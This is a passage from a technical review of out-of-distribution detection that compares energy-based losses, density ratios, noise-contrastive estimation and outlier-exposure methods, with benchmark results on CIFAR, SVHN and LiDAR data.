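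They tested both losses with the same kind of altered images, on six sets of test outliers. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the average AUROC rose from 90.0% for the energy of the original classifier to 96.2% with the hinge loss and 96.3% with the new one. With CIFAR-100, it rose from 80.2% to 83.3% with the hinge loss and 88.0% with the new one. The new loss was clearly better than the hinge loss only on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, and the learning rate may explain part of that difference, because the runs with the new loss started from a rate ten times higher.

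Some alterations were much more useful than others. On CIFAR-10, rotation alone gave an average of 95.8%, nearly as good as all six together, whereas added noise alone lowered the average to 88.0%. The method also failed with a small network when the test outliers were close to the normal data. With CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as outliers, it reduced that network's AUROC from 79.1% to 75.2%, but it raised a larger network's AUROC from 82.3% to 94.6%.

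Real outliers can still work better than altered copies of the normal data if they resemble the test outliers. In one test, the normal data were handwritten Japanese characters and the test outliers were handwritten digits. Fine-tuning with CIFAR-10 photographs as auxiliary outliers raised the AUROC only from 89.6% to 91.4%. Altered copies of the Japanese characters gave 98.6%, and EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in the same style as the digits, gave 99.8%.

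### Relative energy for laser scans

Fixed margins are especially awkward for LiDAR, the laser scanners that many self-driving cars use to measure distances. A scan may contain millions of points from roads, cars and buildings but only a handful from an unexpected object. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the margins with the difference between two energies of the same point.

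They add a small branch to a network that assigns each point to one of $K$ known classes. The branch computes $2K$ logits, with $K$ positive ones for the known classes and $K$ negative ones for outliers. The outlier score is

$$\Delta E(x) = \log \sum_{i \in \text{neg}} \exp(f_i(x)) \;-\; \log \sum_{i \in \text{pos}} \exp(f_i(x))$$

Adding the same amount to all $2K$ logits leaves this score unchanged, so drift in the level no longer affects detection. The negative logits provide a reference for each point, whereas the hinge loss uses one reference for the whole dataset. Dai and Du use a similar subtraction with two energy functions to express "in B but not in A". They note that negation must be relative to another set, because the region outside a bounded set is unbounded.

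If one softmax covers all $2K$ logits, $\Delta E$ is the log of the odds that a point is an outlier. The training loss is therefore the ordinary one for a two-class classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\bigl[\log(1 + e^{\Delta E})\bigr] + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\bigl[\log(1 + e^{-\Delta E})\bigr]$$

The weight $\omega$, which Li and colleagues set to 100, compensates for the scarcity of outliers. Points far on the wrong side affect training the most, while points far on the correct side barely affect it.

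The auxiliary outliers are synthetic. A procedure called Point Raise picks a random spot on the road, gathers the points around it, pulls the more distant ones towards the sensor and lifts the whole cluster by random amounts. The result resembles a laser scan of a small object standing on the road. Pasting in objects from other datasets would be harder, because the density of laser points depends on distance and on what blocks the beam.

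Li and colleagues tested the method on STU, a benchmark of recorded drives with unexpected objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. FPR95 in this case is the share of normal points that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. Average precision measures how many of the flagged points are truly anomalous, averaged over thresholds. On the validation drives, with the same synthetic outliers for all four losses, the results were, in per cent:

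| Loss | AUROC | FPR95 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy hinge | 95.8 | 20.7 | 5.3 |
| VOS energy | 95.7 | 25.1 | 9.8 |
| Dual energy | 96.5 | 19.5 | 5.9 |
| Relative energy | 97.9 | 9.6 | 10.7 |

VOS energy and dual energy are two other losses from work on energy-based detection. Relative energy produces half as many false alarms as the hinge loss. The choice of auxiliary outliers mattered even more. When Li and colleagues used the unlabelled points in the scans instead of the raised clusters, the AUROC of their own method fell to 90.2% and its average precision to 1.5%.

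On the test drives, the method reached an AUROC of 96.3%, compared with 86.7% for the best rival, an ensemble of three networks. But its FPR95 was 21.7%, so catching 95% of anomalous points would mean flagging 21.7% of normal ones. Average precision was 10.2%, so most alarms would be false. AUROC can still be high because anomalous points are so rare. The errors were concentrated at the edges of objects and on strongly curved surfaces.

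The method also makes the network worse at its main task, recognising known objects. A standard score for this fell from 52.7 to 49.0 on STU and from 60.7 to 59.1 on SemanticKITTI, another driving dataset. Training only the new branch leaves that task unaffected, but raises FPR95 on the validation drives from 9.6% to 31.6%.

### A 2026 model without outlier data

Researchers still study energy-based models that learn from their own samples. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) combines one with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Langevin steps first move a sample towards lower energy, the autoencoder then removes artefacts, and further Langevin steps refine the result. Training uses these refined samples as negatives, without an outlier dataset.

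On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Zemouri reports AUROC values between 96.8% and 98.4% for the three best cases. These are the highest scores reached at any point during training. A user could not count on matching them, because choosing when to stop would require the test outliers, which Zemouri does not name. MNIST is also much simpler than CIFAR-10, on which the 2019 model averaged 62%.

Zemouri trained the model 13 times and compared several ways of selecting a version from each run. Versions with the largest energy gap between training images and buffered samples generally produced poor images, and some produced only a few kinds of digit. Their error on a standard measure of sample quality ranged from about 8,800 to 20,600, compared with 2,800 to 4,600 for versions selected by that measure. This is expected under maximum likelihood, because a model that fits its data produces samples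 with the same average energy as the data, so a wide gap indicates a poor fit. When the negatives come from an outlier dataset, however, training aims for a wide gap.

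## Is the trained score still a measure of density?

The trained score is usually not a measure of density. A model fitted only to normal data estimates the density of that data, but most losses that use auxiliary outliers have a different optimum. Depending on the loss, the score approaches a ratio of two densities, their positive difference, or a likelihood blended with uniform predictions. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) derives what several methods would compute with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, and shows that many of them would rank inputs exactly as a simple two-class classifier does.

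### Density as a classifier against static

A detector uses only the order of its scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore call two scores equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every possible pair of normal and outlier distributions. They prove that two scores are equivalent exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such a function preserves the order of any two inputs, so the AUROC doesn't change. For the converse, suppose the normal data consist of a single input and the outliers of a single different input. The AUROC is then 100%, 50% or 0%, depending on whether one input scores higher than the other or they tie. Two scores that have the same AUROC for every such pair must therefore rank all inputs the same way.

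Now suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of normal inputs, with density $p$, and inputs from another distribution, with density $q$. The best possible classifier gives the probability

$$p(\text{in} \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

that $x$ is normal. This probability rises with the ratio $p/q$ and depends on nothing else. The likelihood ratio of two perfect density models is therefore equivalent to a perfect classifier. Changing the proportions of the two kinds of input changes the probabilities but not their order.

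If the other distribution is uniform noise on pixel values between 0 and 1, then $q(x) = 1$ for every image, and the probability becomes $p(x)/(p(x)+1)$. This rises with density, from 50% at a density of 1 to 80% at a density of 4, so ranking images by their true density is the same as ranking them by a perfect classifier's confidence that they are not noise.

Seen this way, density estimation and outlier exposure differ mainly in what the model must distinguish from the normal data. Distinguishing photographs of animals from static requires little knowledge of animals, so Bitterwolf and colleagues see no reason why learning to do it should help the model distinguish animals from other things. Outlier exposure replaces the static with natural images, so the content of the pictures matters.

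However, the equivalence does not fully explain the likelihood failure. A perfect density model of CIFAR-10 would give images of house numbers almost no density, and a perfect classifier trained to separate CIFAR-10 from random pixels would reject them too. But random pixels will practically never form a house number, so training a real classifier on them barely constrains how it scores one.

If the test outliers follow the same distribution as the auxiliary outliers, no score catches more of them than the ratio does at the same false-alarm rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. Järve and colleagues show that density can match the ratio only if any two inputs with the same density under the normal data are also equally common among the outliers. The simplest case is uniformly distributed outliers.

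Some recent detectors estimate the density ratio directly. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) computes the log ratio between the densities of normal images and a cleaned subset of Tiny Images in a single pass through a network. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) scores each pixel with a ratio from a classifier, without estimating the two densities separately.

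### When a classifier can recover the density

A classifier against noise can do more than rank inputs if someone knows the density of the noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, used this to train models with an unknown normalising constant, such as energy-based models. They write the log density as

$$\log p_\theta(x) = -E(x) + c$$

and learn $c$ along with the other parameters. Maximum likelihood could not do this, because raising $c$ would always raise the likelihood. In noise-contrastive estimation, the model instead has to separate data from samples of a known noise density $p_n$, using $\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_n(x)$ as the classifier's logit when the two samples are equally large.

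The classifier learns the ratio of the data density to the noise density, so multiplying by the noise density gives the data density. If an input is 20 times as probable under the data as under the noise, and the noise density there is 0.01, the data density is 0.2. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) proves that the ideal solution is the true density, so it integrates to one even though nothing in the training requires this.

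With auxiliary outliers, the classifier provides only a ratio, here a factor of 20. Converting that ratio into a density of normal data requires the density of web pictures at the given image, which nobody knows. Fitting a second density model to the web pictures would give an estimate, but any errors in that model would carry over into the result.

The theory also gives some guidance on choosing the noise, which must occur wherever the data occur. For example, a model can't learn the density of positive data from noise that is all negative. The noise should also resemble the data, because the model learns little about the data's structure if the two are too easy to tell apart. For normalised models, noise with the same distribution as the data gives an estimate with twice the variance of maximum likelihood when there is as much noise as data, and 1.1 times the variance when there is ten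 times as much.

Uniform noise meets the first requirement but is a poor choice for images. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, its loss fell almost to zero within the first few epochs.

### The optimum of the energy loss

The energy hinge loss that Liu and colleagues introduced also leads to a classifier. Between its margins, $m_{\text{in}}$ for normal inputs and $m_{\text{out}}$ for outliers, both penalties apply, so the expected loss at an input $x$ is proportional to

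$$p(\text{in}\mid x)\,\bigl(E - m_{\text{in}}\bigr)^2 + \bigl(1 - p(\text{in}\mid x)\bigr)\bigl(m_{\text{out}} - E\bigr)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $E$ to zero gives

$$E^*(x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)\, m_{\text{in}} + \bigl(1 - p(\text{in}\mid x)\bigr)\, m_{\text{out}}$$

The minimum must lie between the margins, because only the outlier penalty acts below $m_{\text{in}}$, pushing the energy up, and only the penalty on normal inputs acts above $m_{\text{out}}$, pushing it down. The classification loss does not change this, since it does not constrain the level of the energy.

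With the CIFAR-10 margins of −23 and −5, an input with a 90% probability of being normal has an ideal energy of 0.9 × (−23) + 0.1 × (−5) = −21.2. At 50%, the ideal energy is −14. The ideal energy falls linearly as this probability rises, so ranking inputs by ideal energy is equivalent to ranking them by the likelihood ratio.

The trained score is far from a log density. The two margins are only 18 units apart, or about 26 bits, whereas the average log-likelihoods that Glow assigned to CIFAR-10 and SVHN differed by about 3,300 bits. If a common kind of photograph and a rare kind are both 90% likely to be normal, they get the same energy, however much their densities differ. The formula does not apply to inputs that can come from only one of the datasets. For an input that is certainly normal, any energy at or below −23 is optimal.

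### What uniform predictions estimate

Methods that use class labels can add information that the ratio lacks. One such method gives a classifier an extra "background" class for auxiliary outliers. One minus the probability of this class is $p(\text{in}\mid x)$. Another possible score is the highest probability among the normal classes, which at the optimum equals $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ times the highest class probability an ordinary classifier would give.

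The classifier version of outlier exposure, which trains for uniform predictions on outliers, is similar. With $K$ classes and equal weights for the two parts of the loss, Bitterwolf and colleagues find that the ideal prediction for class $k$ is

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)\; p(k \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1 - p(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

Suppose there are ten classes. One image is 90% likely to be normal, but if it is, its most probable class has a probability of 50%. Another is 50% likely to be normal and clearly belongs to one class if it is. A two-class classifier that separates normal images from outliers ranks the first image as more normal. Outlier exposure ranks the second as more normal, because its top-class probability is 55%, compared with 46% for the first.

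This can be a weakness. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the country of a one-euro coin, trained with poker chips as auxiliary outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the ideal prediction for that side is uniform, as it is for a poker chip. A two-class classifier could easily tell the coin from the chip.

The same calculation applies to the language models of Hendrycks and colleagues, with tokens instead of classes and the preceding text instead of the image. Suppose a token would have a probability of 5% in normal text, but the text before it is only 1% likely to be normal. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the ideal prediction is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.06%. The trained model's probabilities still add up to one, so its score is still a likelihood, but under a new distribution that follows the normal data in familiar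 contexts and approaches uniform guessing elsewhere.

### The difference is neither a ratio nor a density

The positive difference, which is the ideal solution for contrastive flows, is not equivalent to the ratio. Two points are enough to show this:

| Point | $p$ | $q$ | Ratio $p/q$ | Difference $p-q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 |
| B, after stretching | 0.010 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.005 |

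In the first two rows, the ratio ranks A as more normal, while the difference ranks B as more normal. (Rescaling the difference to a total of one does not affect the order.) The disagreement arises because the difference can be written as

$$p - q = p\,\left(1 - \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

The difference equals the density of normal data multiplied by a factor that depends only on the ratio of normal to outlier density. B has ten times the density of A, so its difference is larger even though its factor is 0.5 and A's is 0.9. Where normal data are much more common than outliers, the factor is close to one, and the difference ranks inputs in almost the same order as the density does.

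This matters for smooth images. Schmier and colleagues split an image into its content $s$ and its low-level features $f$, and assume for illustration that images with the same content have the same distribution of low-level features in both datasets. The difference then becomes

$$p(x) - q(x) = p(f \mid s)\,\bigl(p(s) - q(s)\bigr)$$

The term $p(f \mid s)$ cancels in the ratio but remains in the difference. Schmier and colleagues consider this useful because an image whose low-level features are unusual for its content should count as an anomaly. But the term can also bring back part of the preference for smooth images. Although the difference gives no density to content that is more common among the outliers, it still favours smoother images among the rest.

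The ratio's weakness far from both datasets also shows up on images. Schmier and colleagues compared the two scores on pretrained features, with deer as the normal class. When they replaced ImageNet with pictures of horses as the only auxiliary outliers, the ratio's AUROC on the other eight CIFAR-10 classes fell from 96.5% to 75.6%. The contrastive flow's AUROC fell only from 96.7% to 93%, although a plain flow with no auxiliary outliers did slightly better.

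### Densities depend on coordinates

The last row of the table describes the same data with new units around B, which stretches B's neighbourhood to ten times its former length and leaves A unchanged. The data near B are now more spread out, so both densities there fall to a tenth. The difference now ranks A above B, and the densities of the two points are equal. The ratio is unchanged because stretching divides $p$ and $q$ by the same amount.

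Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density itself is a flawed outlier score, however well a model estimates it. With unlimited data, they say, an invertible change in how the data is represented should not affect which inputs count as outliers, but it can change which inputs have low density. For example, replacing each value in a one-dimensional dataset with its percentile makes the distribution uniform, so every value has the same density.

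They also prove that changing the scale of a single coordinate can produce almost any ranking. In two or more dimensions, fixing the distribution in the new coordinates, for example as a standard Gaussian, does not prevent this. A suitable transformation can swap the densities of a normal input and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

One of their examples uses ordinary pixel colours. Almost all the pixels are near black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels all lie in a tiny range of colours, while the near-black pixels are spread over a range a thousand times larger, so the two groups have the same density. A perfect density model therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, even though a person would pick out the white ones as unusual.

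These results rule out a general guarantee, but density can still detect outliers well in suitable coordinates. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the internal features of an image classifier instead of on pixels. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, its likelihood reached an AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 51.7% for the Glow model that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on pixels. With the datasets swapped, it reached 73.1%. The features came from a network trained with class labels, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

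Le Lan and Dinh note that ranking inputs by density amounts to ranking them by the ratio of that density to a uniform background density. Which density is uniform depends on the coordinates, so choosing coordinates implicitly makes an assumption about the outliers. An auxiliary dataset makes that assumption explicit, though it may still be wrong.

### Experiments with the same training

If the equivalences hold in practice, a plain two-class classifier should do about as well as more elaborate methods. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as normal data and OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, as auxiliary outliers. The average covers seven sets of test outliers, including scenes, faces and two kinds of noise. The AUROC values, in per cent, were:

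| Method | Average | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 91.9 | 93.5 | 89.6 |
| Two-class classifier alone | 89.0 | 96.4 | 58.6 |
| Two-class classifier, shared network | 92.5 | 98.8 | 68.3 |
| The same, times top-class probability | 97.3 | 98.7 | 89.7 |
| Background class, $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ | 95.0 | 99.5 | 79.6 |
| Background class, top normal class | 97.2 | 98.9 | 90.5 |
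| Uniform predictions on outliers | 97.3 | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.2 | 96.9 | 76.9 |

The shared network learns to classify the ten kinds of object and to separate normal images from outliers at the same time. All the methods used the same architecture and training schedule, except that energy fine-tuning started from the trained ordinary classifier and lasted only ten epochs. In five repetitions of several of these methods, the standard deviation of each average was below half a point.

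The scores fall into two groups, as the theory predicts. Those that ideally depend only on the ratio, including energy, detect house numbers well but CIFAR-100 poorly. Scores that also use class probabilities detect both well. Density models do not use class labels, so the fairest comparison for them is the two-class classifier alone. Its result on CIFAR-100 is not far above chance.

The gap depends on the auxiliary data. With 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR-100 images, the two-class classifier in the shared network reached 94.8% on CIFAR-100, the same as outlier exposure. Across five combinations of normal and auxiliary data, the methods that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with outliers from the start accepted an average of 18% to 20% of test outliers when they accepted 95% of normal images, compared with 61% for the ordinary classifier.

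### Where trained networks depart from the theory

All these equivalences describe ideal optima. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a method may approach its optimum extremely slowly and that networks have biases of their own. Their experiments without auxiliary photographs show how large the effect can be. In the next table, the first two scores should rank images identically, and so should the last two. The perturbed copies are CIFAR-10 images with a tenth of their pixels changed, following Ren and colleagues. The figures are AUROC in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as normal data:

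| Score | SVHN | LSUN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ likelihood | 7.1 | 89.0 | 53.0 |
| Classifier against uniform noise | 71.2 | 34.7 | 47.3 |
| PixelCNN++ ratio to perturbed copies | 12.6 | 88.9 | 53.6 |
| Classifier against perturbed copies | 55.1 | 66.1 | 47.1 |

All four detect uniform noise perfectly, but the supposedly equivalent scores give very different results on SVHN and LSUN. The ratio's 12.6% on SVHN is also far below the 93.1% that Ren and colleagues reported, although Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same code and settings.

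Normal images among the auxiliary outliers can also make the ratio less reliable in practice, although in theory they do not change the ranking. If they make up 90% of the auxiliary data, a ratio $r$ becomes $r/(0.9r + 0.1)$, which still increases with $r$. But ratios of 10 and 2 become about 1.10 and 1.05, and small errors in two separately trained models can easily reverse the order of values this close. Schmier and colleagues found that the ratio detected outliers less well as the share of normal images grew.

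Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if the two datasets were resized by different methods, a classifier can separate them perfectly using only the resizing artifacts and learn nothing that helps it detect new outliers.

The theory also doesn't cover images that occur in neither dataset, where both densities are zero and the ratio is undefined. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used SVHN's house-number images as the auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-10, the two-class classifier in the shared network recognised new house numbers perfectly. On the other test sets its AUROC averaged 58.5%, and on LSUN's scenes it was 37.3%, worse than chance. Multiplying its output by the top-class probability raised the average to 90.2%.

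## How well does the penalty carry over to new kinds of outliers?

Outlier exposure trains a detector on a chosen set of examples, but the detector also has to recognise outliers that nobody foresaw. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) raised this objection in *WAIC, but Why?* against classifiers trained to separate normal data from a set of anomalies. Such a classifier learns the ratio of the two densities, so someone has to specify the anomalies before training. Choi et al. call this a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, like medical seizures, or unknown in advance, like inputs that an adversary designs.

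One experiment trained four generative adversarial networks (GANs) on points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces artificial examples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Each of the four discriminators learned a different boundary, and none enclosed the data. A discriminator like this can separate the data from the artificial points it has seen and still accept points far from both.

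Choi and colleagues propose an alternative that uses no outliers. For CIFAR-10, they train five Glow models separately and subtract the variance of the five log-likelihoods from their mean, so an image is treated as more likely to be an outlier when its log-likelihoods differ more. This score detected SVHN's house numbers, although a plain average of several Glows does not. They had expected the score to fail and could not fully explain why it worked.

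Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers don't need to know in advance which outliers a model will meet in deployment, because a broad auxiliary set teaches cues that also apply to other outliers. In one example, they fine-tuned an SVHN digit classifier using natural photographs from the web as auxiliary outliers. Its AUROC still rose from 96.4% to 99.8% for detecting icons and emojis, and from 97.9% to almost 100% for photographed letters. The original classifier already detected both well, so this is a fairly easy test of the claim.

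### Breadth matters more than size

Hendrycks and colleagues also investigated what makes a good auxiliary set, but with classifiers rather than density models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from only some CIFAR-100 classes. They measured the result by AUPR, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are outliers) against recall (the share of outliers that the detector flags). Their tests had one outlier for every five normal images, so an uninformative detector would have an AUPR of about 17%.

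| Outlier classes in training | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5 |
| 30 | 85.1 |
| 50 | 85.3 |

Using more than 50 classes hardly improved results further. In the main experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 59.2% without auxiliary outliers and 90.5% with 80 Million Tiny Images. If those averages cover the same test sets, ten classes provide more than half of the gain.

The number of images mattered much less. Using only 50,000 images from Tiny Images made detection negligibly worse, and the main experiments often used about 1% of the collection because fine-tuning was short.

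The auxiliary set may also have to be broad relative to the normal data. Using ten CIFAR-100 classes as auxiliary outliers helped a CIFAR-10 classifier considerably. Using CIFAR-10 as the auxiliary set hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, possibly because ten classes of outliers are too few to mark the boundaries of a hundred normal classes.

Auxiliary outliers are less useful when they differ from the normal data in some superficial way, because the network could satisfy the penalty using that cue alone. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they processed the auxiliary text to resemble the normal text. For the character-level language model, which is a density model, they converted WikiText-2 to lower case and removed characters that do not occur in Penn Treebank. This eliminates some of the formatting cues that may have inflated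 the word-level result. The topic of the auxiliary text seems to matter less. With film reviews as normal data, a classifier reached an average AUROC of 90.1% when the auxiliary text was books from Project Gutenberg and 89.3% when it was Wikipedia articles.

Giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the classifier improved detection of the hardest anomalies, but slightly worsened detection of noise and other images without plausible local patterns. An outlier set chosen only for its closeness to the normal data would therefore make detection of other kinds of outliers less reliable.

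### Making outliers instead of collecting them

The simplest synthetic outliers are normal images with added noise, and these did not work. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. They also tried a GAN that generates images near the boundary between the classifier's classes. The table gives average AUROC values, in per cent, for the same classifier architecture:

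| Normal data | No outliers | GAN images | GAN images, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

The GAN's inventors had reported better results, but they tuned a new network for each kind of test outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues used one network with default settings for every kind, which is closer to real use.

Later methods produce better synthetic outliers by changing the structure of normal data while leaving its texture mostly intact. Wu and colleagues rotated images, and Li and colleagues lifted clusters of laser points from the road. Both kinds of outlier keep much of the local appearance of normal data, so a network cannot rely on a simple signature such as graininess. This evidence comes from classifiers and segmentation networks, so it is uncertain how much applies to a density model's likelihood.

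### When a few outliers are enough

Some experiments need very few outliers. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) uses benchmarks in which one class of images is normal and the other classes of the same dataset are the test outliers. On ImageNet, a classifier trained to separate the normal class from 64 random natural images outperformed the best earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, 128 images were enough to compete with the best methods that train only on normal data.

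Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. On ImageNet, 256 random images were enough to beat the state of the art, which had improved in the meantime, and a single well-chosen image gave an AUROC of 79.3%. However, a user without examples of the test outliers has no obvious way to choose that image well.

They compared ordinary classifiers with a one-class method, which maps normal images close to a central point and outliers away from it. Its loss has the same form as the one Hofmann and colleagues use for text. An ordinary classifier divides the feature space with a flat boundary, so the region it treats as normal can extend indefinitely. The one-class method treats only a ball around the centre as normal. It was better when there were fewer than 32 outliers or when the outliers were uninformative. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it did well with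 a single outlier, whereas ordinary classifiers needed many.

This pattern partly supports Choi and colleagues' objection. An explicit model of normal data offers some protection when the outliers are few or badly chosen, but with enough random photographs, the classifier did not need that protection on the natural-image benchmarks.

These benchmarks favour outlier exposure because the normal class is narrow and the test outliers are other things that people photograph. When Liznerski and colleagues combined many classes into the normal data and left out one as the outlier, their methods needed more auxiliary images. Random photographs were not very informative for a dataset of textures or for MVTec-AD, a set of factory images in which a defective screw may differ from a normal one only by a scratch. Several successful methods for MVTec-AD therefore generate artificial defects.

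They also removed auxiliary training altogether. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, can compare an image with the phrases "a photo of a" followed by the normal class and "a photo of something". This comparison achieved state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without any further training. It requires the name of the normal class, and it still relies on a broad dataset, but uses it in pretraining instead of in an outlier penalty. None of these methods is a density model.

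### Narrow and mixed sets in a density model

The most direct evidence on auxiliary sets for density models comes from Schmier and colleagues' contrastive flows. With deer as the normal class, replacing ImageNet with horses as the auxiliary set lowered the AUROC on the other eight CIFAR-10 classes from 96.7% to 93%, slightly below a plain flow's.

In this case the penalty did not carry over to new outliers. Training the flow to reject horses made it no better at rejecting ships or frogs than training on deer alone. Schmier and colleagues attribute the small loss to the overlap of deer and horses in the feature space, where pushing horses away also pushes away the deer that resemble them.

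The same change greatly improved detection of horses. The AUROC for deer against horses rose from 70.5% with ImageNet as the auxiliary set to about 95% with horses alone. Even mixing a small share of horses into ImageNet helped. Schmier and colleagues therefore recommend that users who know some of the likely outliers add them to a broad set rather than replace it.

The contrastive flow was also robust to normal data among the auxiliary outliers, as the theory of the positive difference predicts. With horses as the normal class, its performance on both deer, the hardest outliers, and the other eight classes stayed nearly constant until horses made up ninety per cent of the auxiliary set. The AUROC fell to about 50% only when the set consisted entirely of horses.

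Schmier and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeated both experiments with Glow models on pixels, so the results do not depend entirely on the pretrained features. With horses among the auxiliary outliers, the pixel models separated deer from horses even better than the models on features did, but they did worse on kinds of outlier missing from the auxiliary set. Pretrained features thus seem to help most with the transfer to new outliers, and these features came from a network that had already been trained on ImageNet.

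Broad auxiliary datasets are easy to find for photographs but not for many other kinds of data. For credit card fraud, the shuffled columns used instead brought no gain over a plain flow. When no broad dataset exists, Schmier and colleagues consider known outliers the best choice, with slightly altered copies added if necessary. Noise or shuffled columns remain a fallback, but their experiment gives no reason to expect either to help.

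### How new are the test outliers?

Most results on outlier exposure come from test sets that are separate datasets from the auxiliary set but may contain the same kinds of things. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues used Tiny Images as an auxiliary set and removed every picture that appears in the CIFAR datasets, but not other pictures of the same kinds of object. Tiny Images came from web searches for tens of thousands of nouns, so it contains examples of almost anything that has a name.

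The overlap can matter a great deal. For the shared network of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 94.8% with auxiliary outliers from Tiny Images but 68.3% with OpenImages. Part of the difference may come from how the images were collected and resized rather than from overlap, but in either case the higher figure would not reliably predict performance on new outliers.

Overlap affects the contrastive flows too, since ImageNet contains all the CIFAR classes. On the CelebA faces, which lack this overlap, the contrastive flow beat a plain flow by about four points. With features from a different network, Inception-v3, the advantage shrank to two points (80.7% against 78.7%), about the size of the variation between runs. Schmier and colleagues say the methods with auxiliary data did not win more clearly because the overlap was missing.

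But overlap cannot explain every success. ImageNet has no category for house numbers, yet the contrastive flow improved most on SVHN. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in many ways, and the model seems to learn at least some of these differences from a broad set of pictures.

The distance between the test outliers and the normal data may be as important as their distance from the auxiliary set. The averages that Hendrycks and colleagues report for classifiers hide this. The table shows AUROC in per cent before and after fine-tuning, with Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR datasets and a large part of ImageNet for the scenes of Places365:

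| Normal data | Test outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Blobs (artificial shapes) | 75.3 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365 | Icons | 82.7 | 99.9 |
| Places365 | Places69 (69 other kinds of scene) | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |

Blobs and icons became easy to detect, but new scenes remained almost as hard to tell from known scenes as before. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, AUROC hardly changed and AUPR fell from 34.3% to 32.6%. The reverse pair, in the last row, improved, so similarity between datasets does not always prevent a gain. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images, so a shared source alone does not ensure success either. CIFAR-100 was also among the hardest test sets for the density model, PixelCNN++, even after outlier exposure.

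Tuning can also leak information about the test. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this by choosing the penalty weight on artificial validation outliers that they did not use for testing, such as normal images cut into 16 shuffled pieces, averages of two images, and images with inverted colours. Schmier and colleagues tuned their flows, and decided when to stop training, by how well the flows separated normal validation data from ImageNet validation data. This criterion uses no test images, but it favours models that are good at rejecting the auxiliary set. Since ImageNet contains the CIFAR classes, the criterion also favours models that do well on the CIFAR tests.

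The creators of the original auxiliary set, 80 Million Tiny Images, withdrew it in mid-2020 and asked others to stop using it, after other researchers had found derogatory terms among its categories and offensive pictures. Later work has used ImageNet, OpenImages or the cleaned subset of 300,000 images from Hendrycks and colleagues. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that such a replacement can change a score by more than twenty points, so comparisons between papers with different auxiliary sets are weak evidence of which loss is better.

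### What a guarantee would require

A short calculation shows why breadth helps and where its protection ends. Let $q$ be the distribution of the auxiliary outliers, $t$ that of the test outliers, and $A$ the set of inputs that the detector accepts as normal. Suppose no input is more than $C$ times as common among the test outliers as among the auxiliary ones, so that $t(x) \le C\,q(x)$ everywhere. Adding this up over all the inputs in $A$ gives

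$$t(A) \le C\, q(A)$$

The detector therefore misses test outliers at most $C$ times as often as auxiliary ones. Suppose one in a thousand auxiliary images shows a horse, and the test outliers are horses of the same sort. Then $C$ is 1,000. A detector that accepts one in 10,000 auxiliary images will miss at most a tenth of the horses. But if it accepts one in a hundred, the bound is useless, because every horse could be among the accepted images.

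The experiment with deer is consistent with this explanation. Horses are a small part of ImageNet, so a flow can satisfy most of the penalty without separating them from deer. When horses made up the whole auxiliary set, the flow could no longer do this.

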